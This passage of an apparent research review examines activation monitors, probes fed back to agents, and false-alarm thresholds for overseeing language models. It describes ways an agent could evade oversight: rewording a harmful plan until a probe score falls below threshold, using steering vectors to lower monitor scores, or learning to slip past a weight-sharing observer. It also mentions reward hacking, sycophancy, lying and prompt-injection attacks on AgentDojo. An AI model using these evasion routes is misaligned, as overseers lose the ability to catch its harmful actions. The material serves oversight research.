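Lack of access to Qwen's activations can't explain scores this low. GLM-5.3 reached 0.828 without any of this training. On WeirdChat, it scored 0.995 from the transcript alone, so a monitor can do well there without the activations, yet the trained outside models scored only between 0.52 and 0.63. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in the training or in how the models handled the answer format.

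The task-by-task results for Inkling-Small make the comparison look even weaker. Its best mean in the detailed results is 0.663, not 0.684. About two-thirds of the gap between that run and the observer comes from WeirdChat and reward hacking, where much of the evidence is in the text. On lies under harm pressure, probably the task closest to asking what the assistant privately believes, Inkling-Small scored 0.851 and the observer scored 0.814.

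### Reading a state or predicting behaviour

The researchers doubt that the observer reads internal states. They trained it only on visible outputs, so it may have learned to model the assistant's behaviour as any predictor would. They accept that its advantage over outside models doesn't show that it can describe states the outputs don't reflect.

The design of the training and tests supports this doubt. When the researchers delete the system prompt from a hidden-trait example, the observer loses access to the activations that produced the reply. It can read only those the model computes when it rereads the reply without the prompt, so any sign of the trait must come from the text. In the main tests, the retrained model also reads transcripts that the original assistant wrote. The reward-hacking test omits the earlier steps of the task as well. Some value-leakage questions ask about a bet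 that the assistant never saw, so there is no past state to read.

The observer could still benefit from sharing the assistant's weights. To answer a question about a hypothetical bet, it could internally work out how it would respond and report the result. Binder, Chua and colleagues call this self-simulation in *Looking Inward* (2024). It would help predict typical behaviour but might not reveal an unusual state during a particular run.

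A better test would be to plant a state while the assistant writes its reply and then question the observer. This would at least show whether the observer can use information that is missing from the transcript. The researchers suggest experiments of this kind but did not run them.

One experiment compared monitors on 489 multiple-choice questions about a reply the assistant had not yet written. The activation oracle answered 71% correctly, the observer 63%, GLM-5.3 48%, and a trained outside model 43%. The oracle had been trained to predict similar replies, which helps explain its lead. It is also a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so its lead over GLM-5.3 could come partly from a tendency to respond as the assistant does, rather than from reading the activations it received.

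### Whether a model explains itself best

Earlier researchers also tried to establish privileged access by comparing a model's account of itself with another model's account of it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) states the requirement that a model with privileged access should do better than another model with the same external information.

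Binder and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as whether a number would be even or odd. They then trained GPT-4o to predict the same kinds of properties of Llama's answers. On new datasets, Llama predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a self-predicting model to behave differently, and its predictions moved towards the new behaviour without further training in prediction. The method failed when a prediction required reasoning about a long output, such as a story.

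A model could have this advantage without looking inward, because it is more similar to itself than any other model is. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities that the same models and others gave to the text. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity predicted.

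*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The researchers measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its behaviour, then replaced the explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family tested, even when the other model was stronger. However, the replacements came only from other model families, so similarity between the model giving the explanation and the model being predicted could explain this result too.

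In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate given directions inside Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these models were close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the comparison more revealing. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first compares the descriptions with existing ones, and the second measures how well descriptions of ordinary activations predict where in a text the activation is strong.

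| Model that writes the description | Match with existing descriptions | Prediction from ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model under study | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3-8B did as well as the model under study, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse on ordinary activations. Li and colleagues found that performance generally rose with the similarity between the two models' activations. They call this advantage privileged access, but closely related models have it too. If the same holds for observers, a close relative of the assistant might observe it nearly as well, without sharing habits that the assistant acquired in later training. The work on introspective oversight made comparisons only with models from other families, so this remains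 untested.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the full outcome correctly 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training. A monitor that could do this for influences that researchers had not planted would be valuable, but the experiment did not include a model closely related to Qwen3-8B for comparison.

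Models don't always predict their own behaviour better than other models do. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions about their own behaviour, such as how likely an edit to the prompt was to change their answer. Training improved overall scores in three model families, but a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. There was an own-model advantage when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that success depends at least as much on the predicting model's general capability as on whether it is predicting itself.

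In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about AI agents in general, a control that the introspective oversight experiments lack. They measured how often 12 models, some of them the same model with and without reasoning, misbehaved or succeeded under various conditions in nine evaluations. They then showed each model the exact test items and asked it to predict its own rates. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour. Its answers about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with its behaviour, and other models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. The models had no special training for this, so the result doesn't show what a trained observer can learn. But an observer could also score well by knowing which situations lead most assistants to give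 in to a user. Asking it the same questions about assistants in general would show how much of its score is specific to Qwen.

Models reported harmful behaviour at a rate 15 percentage points lower when the question was worded to ask about themselves rather than about a generic agent. This may help explain why the observer, which describes the assistant in the third person, outperformed an assistant that the oversight researchers trained on similar data to answer in the first person. The first-person assistant's mean was 0.877.

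Lindsey reads the earlier results as evidence that models predict themselves better than they predict others, because they have access to the abstractions they have learned. On this reading, the results don't show that models are aware of their own processing. The distinction matters for an observer because knowing the assistant's general tendencies is different from detecting what drove a particular reply.

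### An assistant that became easier to monitor

Training the observer unexpectedly helped the other methods, which all did better on average when the researchers repeated the five tests on transcripts from the retrained assistant.

| Monitor | Original assistant | Retrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| Direct question to the assistant | 0.776 | 0.892 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 | 0.849 |
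| GLM-5.3, from the transcript | 0.828 | 0.848 |

The improvement varied, with most methods doing better on sycophancy, lies and value leakage but worse on reward hacking and WeirdChat. After training, asking the assistant directly worked almost as well as asking the observer, perhaps because the skill of reporting accurately carried over between the roles.

That can't explain why the activation oracle improved. On sycophancy, its AUROC rose from 0.638 to 0.829 after observer training, but only to 0.639 after honesty training. This suggests that observer training made the assistant's activations easier to decode. If the assistant's misbehaviour had instead become more obvious, GLM-5.3 should have improved more than it did. The researchers also collected new test cases for each version of the assistant, so some of the differences could come from the cases. The retrained assistant was clearly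 sycophantic in only 43.8% of the cases in which the original was.

Training the assistant to report on itself, without a separate role, brought similar gains but lowered the activation oracle's AUROC for fabricated code execution from 0.858 to 0.684. Observer training left it almost unchanged. The researchers don't know why, but they count the drop as a reason to keep the roles separate.

### A monitor that shares the assistant's faults

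All of these results come from one model. The researchers collected its transcripts with reasoning switched off, so they did not compare the observer with a monitor that reads the chain of thought. They also did not test the observer on models fine-tuned to hide an objective, such as those in AuditBench. The test sets contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary use would. For example, the researchers found only 73 lies under harm pressure among 4,056 clear cases, and matched them with 73 honest answers.

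The observer's main attraction is that an overseer can ask it any question, but the researchers scored only its choices between fixed answers. Its longer explanations may contain invented details, as activation decoders' explanations do.

Sharing weights also creates a risk that an outside monitor doesn't have. If training makes the assistant deceptive, the observer may become deceptive too. Nobody has shown this happening, but training the observer changed the assistant, so training the assistant could plausibly change the observer. The observer may also become outdated as the assistant changes. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the model's descriptions of itself were partly out of date.

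The researchers advise developers not to use the observer's reports as a training signal for the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. For example, suppose a successful hack adds 1 point to the assistant's score and a report of hacking subtracts 2. If the observer reports 90% of ordinary hacks, they score 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points on average, and training discourages them. If it reports only 30% of subtler hacks, they score 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, and training encourages them. The number of reports could then fall while the assistant continued to hack.

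Because the observer shares the assistant's weights, training the assistant could also change the observer so that it stops reporting hacks it used to catch, even if the assistant's methods stay the same. Developers can avoid the direct incentive by using reports only to decide which conversations to investigate. But if they keep retraining the assistant until the reports stop, they are still selecting for an assistant that the observer doesn't flag.

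## Giving the reading back to the running model

The observer's answers go to an overseer, and the assistant never sees them. Other designs give a reading to the model while it is still working, in the hope that it will correct itself before anyone has to step in.

### One step under each design

Suppose an agent can send email for a company, and a user asks it to bill customers for work that nobody did. A probe on the agent's activations estimates a 70% chance that the agent will refuse.

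The system can insert the reading without a request from the agent by adding a line such as "Estimated likelihood of refusal: 70%" to the conversation before the agent's next step. The agent then has to process that line along with the rest of its context.

If the agent can call the probe as a tool, the probe appears in its list of tools alongside the email tool. When the agent writes a call to the probe, the software pauses the model, scores the activations so far and returns a score such as 70%, as it would return a web search result. If the agent uses the email tool without first calling the probe, it doesn't receive a score.

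If the software, rather than the agent, acts on the reading, it compares the 70% with a threshold, perhaps 50%, and either blocks the email or starts the reply with the opening words of a refusal. The agent may never receive the reading.

In the first two designs, the model receives the reading as ordinary text, which it can misinterpret or ignore. The reading also describes activations from before the model received it, so it is slightly out of date by the time the model acts.

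### The same signal with opposite effects

*PaaT* compares these designs on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step agent tasks, using probes for a model's confidence and its likelihood of refusing. Agents that could call the probes complied with fewer harmful requests, but giving agents the same signal when they hadn't asked for it could make them comply with more. When the system enforced the reading, compliance fell by more than half in small models, whose safety training is weakest.

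The ICML 2026 listing has only an abstract, which gives no compliance rates, numbers of runs or model names. The first two effects could therefore be small, and "can raise" might refer to one model among several. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model with more information about itself will behave better.

The abstract doesn't explain why insertion might backfire. If the probe wrongly puts the likelihood of refusal at 10%, the agent may take the low reading as a sign that the request is acceptable. The tool might help mainly because being able to check the likelihood of refusal reminds the agent that it can refuse. Testing a version that returned random numbers would show whether the readings themselves contribute to the benefit.

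### Acting on the reading without asking the model

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes a method called Probe&Prefill. Agents often call a calculator or a search engine for questions they could answer directly, which costs time and money. To find out when a model needs a tool, the researchers made it answer without one and labelled the tool necessary if it failed. They trained a linear probe on 900 such examples, using the activations of all layers at the prompt's last token. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for six Qwen and Llama models.

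Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, the probe estimates an 8% chance that the model needs a tool, and the threshold is 50%. The software starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues it. For a multiplication of two numbers in the trillions, the probe might estimate 95%, and the reply would start with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model can still go against its opening sentence.

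With the threshold at 50%, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models that tools were expensive saved about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because it also discouraged necessary calls. The project page for *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* gives the reduction in calls as 48%. That figure probably comes from the drop of 0.48 calls per task, but the models averaged more than one call per task, so the percentage reduction is smaller.

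The Llama models only partly followed the opening sentence. To control them, the researchers had to write the start of either a final answer or a tool call, so that the model could not choose between the two. Even a system that writes part of a model's output may therefore depend on the model to follow what was written.

The paper's title claims more than the probe can show. Many of the hard tasks involve enormous numbers or facts about invented people, so the probe may have learned to recognise questions that look hard. It still scored at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so it does more than tell easy tasks from hard ones. For saving tool calls, the prediction only needs to be right, whether or not the model "knows" that it needs a tool.

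Systems can use safety readings in the same way. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that continuously scores the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk that it contains invented facts, all while the model is writing. Its developers studied using these scores to restrict which tokens the model can choose next and to intervene in medical replies that look risky.

### When a warning is not enough

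Probe&Prefill works partly because the model has a better action available, such as using a calculator when it can't multiply two huge numbers. If the reading instead indicates that the model's reasoning is wrong, the model may not be able to produce better reasoning.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. On new problems, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across five models. The probes did best on Qwen2.5-3B, whose own confidence ratings were much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

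They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of that model and its 7-billion-parameter relative:

| Strategy | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | 60% | 70% |
| Always ask for a revision | 57% | 67% |
| Let the probe choose between two answers | 60% | 70% |
| Ask for a revision only when the answer is wrong | 61% | 71% |

The last strategy uses the answer key, so it shows what a perfect probe could achieve. The 3B model got 40% of the problems wrong, and a perfect warning raised its accuracy by one point, so the model corrected only about one error in 40. A more accurate probe would therefore not have helped much. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model revises its answer using the same flawed computation that produced it. They did not try training a model to respond to the signal, and larger models may be better at revising.

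A more useful reading might show whether the model can fix the error. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that activations predict this with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 when the model checks answers the researchers supplied. The AUROC was substantially lower when the model checked its own answers, as an agent would normally have to do.

Warnings may also help when the model only needs to stop what it is doing. Reasoning models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, and *PaaT* lists such loops among the failures that agents can't anticipate. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) used a linear classifier on the activations to predict loops, on average more than 40 sentences before the repetition began. That would give an agent time to abandon its approach, or the system time to restart the agent.

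### Teaching a model to report on its own functioning

A model might not need an outside probe if it could learn to read its own activations. Geiping (2026) tested this in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, using questions that have a definite right answer. Proprioception is the human sense of where one's limbs are, and Geiping uses the word for a model's ability to report mechanical facts about its own processing.

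Geiping trained mixture-of-experts models, in which most or all layers contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer isn't in the text, but software can record it while the model runs.

Training changes the router's choices, so Geiping recomputed the correct answers at each step. With outdated answers, the model could only have learned to guess from the text. Geiping also gave less weight to questions that could be answered correctly from a lookup table of the most common answer for each word and layer.

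The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Geiping trained a separate copy for each group of related questions.

| Question about a given token | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| What was the most likely next token, other than the one that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
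| How uncertain was the prediction of the next token, in bits? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| From which layer on did the top prediction stay the same? | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| What share of the routing weight did the top expert receive? | 5.6% | 8.4% |

A copy trained only on the first question reached 70.5%, compared with about 3% for guessing. The last two rows show hardly any learning beyond the lookup table. Models can therefore learn to report some facts about their processing, but not every fact that software can record.

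It is less certain that the model gets its answers by reading its internal state. Tiny rounding differences sometimes change which expert comes first when the same text runs twice. In those cases, the model usually named one of the two leading experts, but its choice between them was no better than chance. Its reading may be imprecise, but a model that had learned to predict the router from the text would fail in the same way. When Geiping overrode the routing, the reports stayed above chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one.

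The skill also didn't carry over reliably to detecting injected concepts. After training on questions about next-token predictions, the model reported an injected concept in 20.6% of runs that had one and 34.9% of runs that didn't. Results on tests of honesty and harmful behaviour were broadly unchanged. The ability to identify which expert processed a word evidently neither helps a model detect that something is wrong with it nor changes how it behaves.

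### Annotating a model's reasoning with its mood

One proposal for giving readings back concerns emotions. Researchers have found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent emotion concepts and influence how often it flatters users, games its tasks or resorts to blackmail. They use the term "functional emotions" for representations that affect behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people.

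Under the proposal, a monitor would track these directions while the model reasons, and software would add notes to the written reasoning. If the model considered blackmail while the direction for desperation was active, the software would add a note that the model had been feeling desperate, perhaps with advice on how to respond. In a later version, the system would insert the report between the user's message and the model's reply. A second model could write each note to suit the situation.

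The proposal is untested. One argument for it is that models such as Claude mostly favour good behaviour and misbehave when they aren't paying attention to what they are doing. If so, a note telling the model its reading could have the same effect as noticing one's anger before sending an email. Another argument is that the note would put less pressure on the model to deceive than a monitor that punishes it, because the model still decides what to do.

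The closest evidence is discouraging, since these notes are a form of passive insertion, which could increase harmful compliance in *PaaT*. A note about desperation might make things worse, because language models continue the text they receive, and a model that has just read that it is desperate may write what a desperate character would do. Researchers could test this by comparing accurate notes with notes taken from a different conversation.

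The labels may also be wrong. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail* argues that some functional emotions serve purposes with no clear human counterpart, including a role in reward hacking. A note that labels such a state "desperate" would give the model a familiar but misleading explanation of its own behaviour.

### Introspection or an outside reader

The proposal's author also wants to train models to notice such states without a monitor. A critic replied that an outside reader should always do at least as well as the model itself. An activation decoder starts as a copy of the model, so it inherits whatever ability the model has to represent itself, and further training makes it better at reading activations. The model's habits of speech may also lead it to omit or distort what it finds when it reports on itself.

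A defender of introspection answered that current decoders may lose much of the detail. They receive only selected activations, and their training may not teach them every concept the model uses. A model trained from the start to represent itself might develop a better way of reading its states than researchers would design. The defender conceded that this doesn't seem feasible at present.

The critic's argument is sound only if the copy receives everything the model has access to and its training succeeds. Existing activation oracles don't meet the first condition, since they read a few activations from one to five layers. A developer could fix this by giving the copy the activations of every earlier token at every layer, but the copy would then nearly fill the observer role. The two sides would disagree about little more than whether to call the reader a copy or a part of the model.

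They also discussed whether a model counts as introspecting if it receives readings from its own probe. If "the model" includes the probe, the answer is yes by definition, because the combined system is reading itself. Both sides disliked this conclusion because any language model with a classifier attached would then qualify. Geiping likewise distinguishes proprioception from tools that let an agent query its own internals, because such tools only observe from outside. *PaaT* nevertheless describes its agents as "proprioceptive".

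An outside probe can be wrong independently of the model, and developers can measure its errors and replace it without retraining the model. A model's introspective reports, like the observer's answers, may change whenever developers retrain the model.

### A model that does not want to correct itself

Inserted readings and callable probes rely on the model behaving better when it knows more about its own state. This is plausible for an agent that is confused, overconfident or stuck in a loop. But telling an agent that it is deliberately pursuing a harmful aim gives it no reason to stop, and it can ignore an inserted reading or never call the probe.

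It could also use the readings to avoid detection. Suppose the agent can check its score as often as it likes, and each rewording of a harmful plan has a 20% chance of scoring below the alarm threshold. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten rewordings passes is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Without access to the score, the agent would have to submit one version and would pass 20% of the time.

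In neurofeedback experiments, a model receives scores computed from its own activations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An et al., 2025) reports that models could shift some of their activations towards a requested label, within limits. But a model can also change its score by working out which sentences score high, without access to its activations.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates these explanations. In each turn, the subject model sees the score of its latest sentence and tries to move the next sentence's score in a given direction. For comparison, a different model writes the sentences and sees the subject's scores. If the subject moves its own scores further than an equally capable model does, it must be using something that the other model lacks. The subject showed only limited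 control of this kind.

That result offers little protection against evasion, because an agent can learn from a probe's scores which wording passes, without access to its own activations. An outside model could do the same.

Some experiments let models change their own activations directly. In a two-to-three-day hackathon, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave two Qwen3 models 40 steering vectors to use as tools. An agent that also sees its monitoring score could, in principle, look for a vector that lowers the score without changing its plan.

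Training could make the readings less effective even if the model starts out cooperative. Suppose a note leads an agent to abandon a trick that would have earned it a high score. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the score will favour versions of the agent that ignore the note. The annotation proposal avoids this pressure only if developers leave the notes out of such training or reward the agent for following them.

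System enforcement doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but it still depends on the probe. Developers could combine the designs by letting the agent query one probe for confidence or loops, while withholding the scores of a separate probe for harmful behaviour. They could also limit the number of queries and log them, so that an agent that rewords the same plan until its score falls would leave a record.

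## What activations add to the transcript, and when a score justifies an alarm

An activation reading is worth having only if it improves on what a good reader could learn from the transcript, whether it goes to an overseer or to the running model. Someone then has to decide which scores should set off an alarm, and a monitor that ranks cases well can still raise far more false alarms than anyone could investigate.

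### What activations could add in principle

A model computes its activations from the text it receives. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, draws out a consequence: anyone with the model's weights and everything the model has read could recompute every activation. For such a person, the activations contain no extra information about what the model will do. In symbols:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

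Y is the behaviour to predict, A is the activation, and O is everything observable up to that point. The expression on the left measures how much someone who already knows O would learn about Y from A.

Probes can still be useful, because no real monitor extracts everything from a text, and a probe reuses what the model has already computed from it. The limit also assumes that the monitor has all the text the model was given. If the monitor lacks the system prompt, the activations may reveal part of it.

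The text determines any state that arises on its own, so activations can only make information about it easier to extract. Their practical value depends on how much they help a monitor of limited ability. Activations can add information about an injected vector, because the text doesn't determine it.

### Reading the same conversation again

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* tests how much a monitor gains from the activations that produced a behaviour. The researchers gave four Qwen and Gemma models accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. The user's message included a hint that favoured one answer. The researchers kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to judge whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

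Each monitor was a very small set of weights added to the model and switched on only after the conversation had ended. It could use the stored activations from the whole conversation, much as the observer role does. To test whether a monitor can read information missing from the text, the researchers added either a random vector or its negative to the model's activations. Monitors learned to tell which had been added if the vector was large enough.

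The researchers then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each conversation:

- In the paraphrased version, another model had rewritten the account in different words.
- In the serialized version, every word stayed the same, but the whole exchange appeared inside a single user message, with tags to show who had written what.
- In the system-prompted version, the conversation kept its wording and format but began with a note that it was a replay of a completed exchange.

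The same model processed each version, so the monitors received nearly the same content but different activations. They still had to predict what had happened in the original conversation. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over five training runs, along with a baseline that uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative.

| What the monitor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
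|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased version | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized version | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted version | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Preference between the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations gave the best result for every model, but they beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the lead was too small to distinguish from zero. The original activations also beat all three altered versions on a second task, in which an injected note contained an instruction for an agent to accept a code change.

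The preference score does well because a model that only slightly prefers the hinted answer would probably have answered differently without the hint. It is much less reliable in cases where paraphrasing the account changes the answer the model gives without a hint. For one model, the score's AUROC was 0.275 lower on those cases than on the rest. Monitors with the original activations also did worse on those cases, but they still had the highest average score there for all four models, often by a wider margin than on the full test set. The original activations may matter most when small details of the wording decide the answer.

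An overseer who had saved only the transcript could run it through the same model later and monitor it almost as well. But this would still be activation monitoring, since every trained monitor in the table relied on the model's processing of the text. The experiment doesn't show that a different model could do as well by reading the transcript.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for activation decoders in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen also led the earlier work that introduced activation oracles.

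To find such behaviour, they sampled 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for anything unexpected in the replies, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. When Claude renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused the mistake.

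Each experiment provides a question with a known answer. Claude Opus 4.8 received the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it made it at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. In some runs, Opus could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (which splits an activation into many features with short descriptions).

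None of the tools improved on the predictions that Opus made from the transcript alone, for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success. Opus did use the tools' output, which sometimes led it to the right answer but at other times misled it or lacked the information it needed.

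The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This helps explain why the same tools do well on models with planted secrets. If researchers fine-tune a model to hide the word "moon", the word may show up in the activations without appearing in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, among many other things that had no effect. An auditor has to find out which of them mattered, and a list of the concepts in the activations doesn't show this. The tools that found planted secrets therefore did not have the same success explaining these behaviours.

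Karvonen and colleagues did not test trained probes, and some edits may have effects that no reader could predict without trying them. They studied only behaviour that a change to the prompt could explain, so their results may not apply to an unspoken belief, such as a suspicion of being tested. They still regard the failure as a bad sign for such cases, where nobody can check the tools' answers.

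They also re-examined four case studies from the original NLA work, including the model that answered English prompts in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have helped the researchers choose between several plausible guesses.

Activations may be more useful before the model has written anything. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* suggests this, since its activation oracle had the lead in predicting replies that the model had not yet written.

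### Reading an attack and acting on it

An agent that reads a malicious instruction doesn't always follow it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) uses "exposure" to mean that the agent has read the instruction, and "commitment" to mean that it later chooses an unsafe action. A monitor that detects exposure helps find attacks, but it can't show which will succeed.

Sinha used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. In one case, a user asks for the date of the next yoga class, and the calendar contains an instruction to delete a file. Qwen2.5-7B made an unsafe tool call in 141 of 280 cases. In another 99, it read the attack but did something else. The remaining 40 contained no attack.

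Sinha trained the first probe in the obvious way, by comparing the 141 unsafe cases with all the others. The probe mostly learned to detect exposure to the attack. It flagged every unsafe case before the agent acted, but it also flagged all 99 cases where the agent ignored the attack. It separated those 99 from the clean cases with an AUROC of 1.000. Among the attacked cases, it predicted which would become unsafe with an AUROC of only 0.67.

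Sinha then trained new probes on the attacked cases alone, so that they could no longer use exposure to tell the two groups apart. The best probe predicted the unsafe call with an AUROC of 0.853. It could do this up to two steps early, the most that these three-step runs allowed. A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs in the visible text scored 0.855. On user tasks absent from training, the probe's score fell to 0.795 and the text classifier's to 0.780.

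The text classifier's success suggests that both monitors may be predicting which situations the agent is likely to mishandle, and not necessarily reading a decision it has already made. Qwen predicted its own behaviour poorly, scoring only 0.615 when asked how likely it was to comply with the attack. A classifier trained on NLA descriptions of the same activations scored 0.570, so the descriptions had lost most of what the probe could use.

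Neither activations nor text had a clear advantage under new conditions. On four other styles of attack, the text classifier scored 0.794, the best probe from the main test scored 0.572, and a simpler probe that compares each activation with two group averages scored 0.756. On travel tasks, they scored 0.717, 0.684 and 0.837 respectively. The two tests contained only 33 and 15 unsafe cases, so the rankings could easily change with more data.

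The probe trained on the mixed cases detected different things in the two models. On Mistral-7B, it predicted unsafe calls fairly well but tended to score clean cases above cases where the agent had ignored an attack. On OLMo-2-7B, it detected both exposure and commitment. A developer therefore can't tell from a probe's training what it detects, and has to test it separately on cases that all contain an attack. Probes trained only on attacked cases scored 0.896 on Mistral-7B and 0.912 on OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.945 and 0.921 for the text classifiers.

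This may explain some poor results with probes trained on artificial contrasts. Sinha describes an experiment by Fomin and colleagues in which a direction separated the constructed examples perfectly but did not fire in any of 342 cases where the model then acted unsafely. The training contrast is one possible reason, though Sinha did not reanalyse their data.

### A million runs with a hundred harmful ones

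Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the alarms are:

true alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all takes a reviewer about 1,680 hours. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there are still 90 true alarms but only about 100 false ones. Nearly half the alarms are then real, and checking them all takes about 32 hours.

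The false-positive rate also helps determine whether the system should act without a reviewer. If the system blocks every flagged run, a 1% rate means blocking 111 harmless runs for each harmful one, and a 0.01% rate means blocking about one harmless run for each harmful one. The higher ratio may be acceptable if the harm is a biological weapon, but hardly if it is an unwanted email.

Few published tests come near such a low false-alarm rate, and the probe of McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues missed more than half of the high-stakes cases even at a rate of 1%. A two-stage cascade can lower the rate if the stages don't make the same mistakes. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms.

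### One alarm for one task

A false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a case. Many monitors score an agent at every step, but a reviewer investigates a whole task. The chance of at least one false alarm in a task grows with each step, as it did with each token in the test for unspoken suspicion. Gao calculates that if steps are independent, a rate of 5% per step becomes 40% over ten steps and 64% over 20. In the example of a million runs, applying the 0.01% rate to each step instead of each run would raise the number of false alarms from 100 to about 5,000 if each run had 50 steps.

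Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If the same harmless feature raises the score at every step, the alarm rate per task may be no higher than the rate per step. At the other extreme, it can be as high as the rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. A developer therefore has to count alarms by task to know how many tasks a reviewer will have to check.

Retries raise the same problem. Gao ran each AgentDojo case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor's score on any harmless attempt exceeded the threshold. This method suits a system that may retry a task several times. With false alarms limited to 5%, a monitor that read only the text caught 2 of 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. When Gao used one attempt per case and set a new threshold, the same monitor caught 5 of 14. These numbers are small, but they show that a result for one way of running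 an agent may not apply to another.

### Thresholds on new data

To choose a threshold, a developer can collect harmless tasks that were not used to train the monitor, record the highest score from each, and set the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it. Gao did this with 100 harmless AgentDojo cases. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 100 scores gave 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of new cases would set off an alarm, provided the new cases came from the same source as the first 100.

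On 75 new harmless cases, the monitor that read activations raised 14 false alarms (18.7%), and a monitor that combined activations with text raised 15 (20%). If the new cases had resembled the earlier ones, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The agent and the type of attack were the same, so the change in user tasks is the likely cause.

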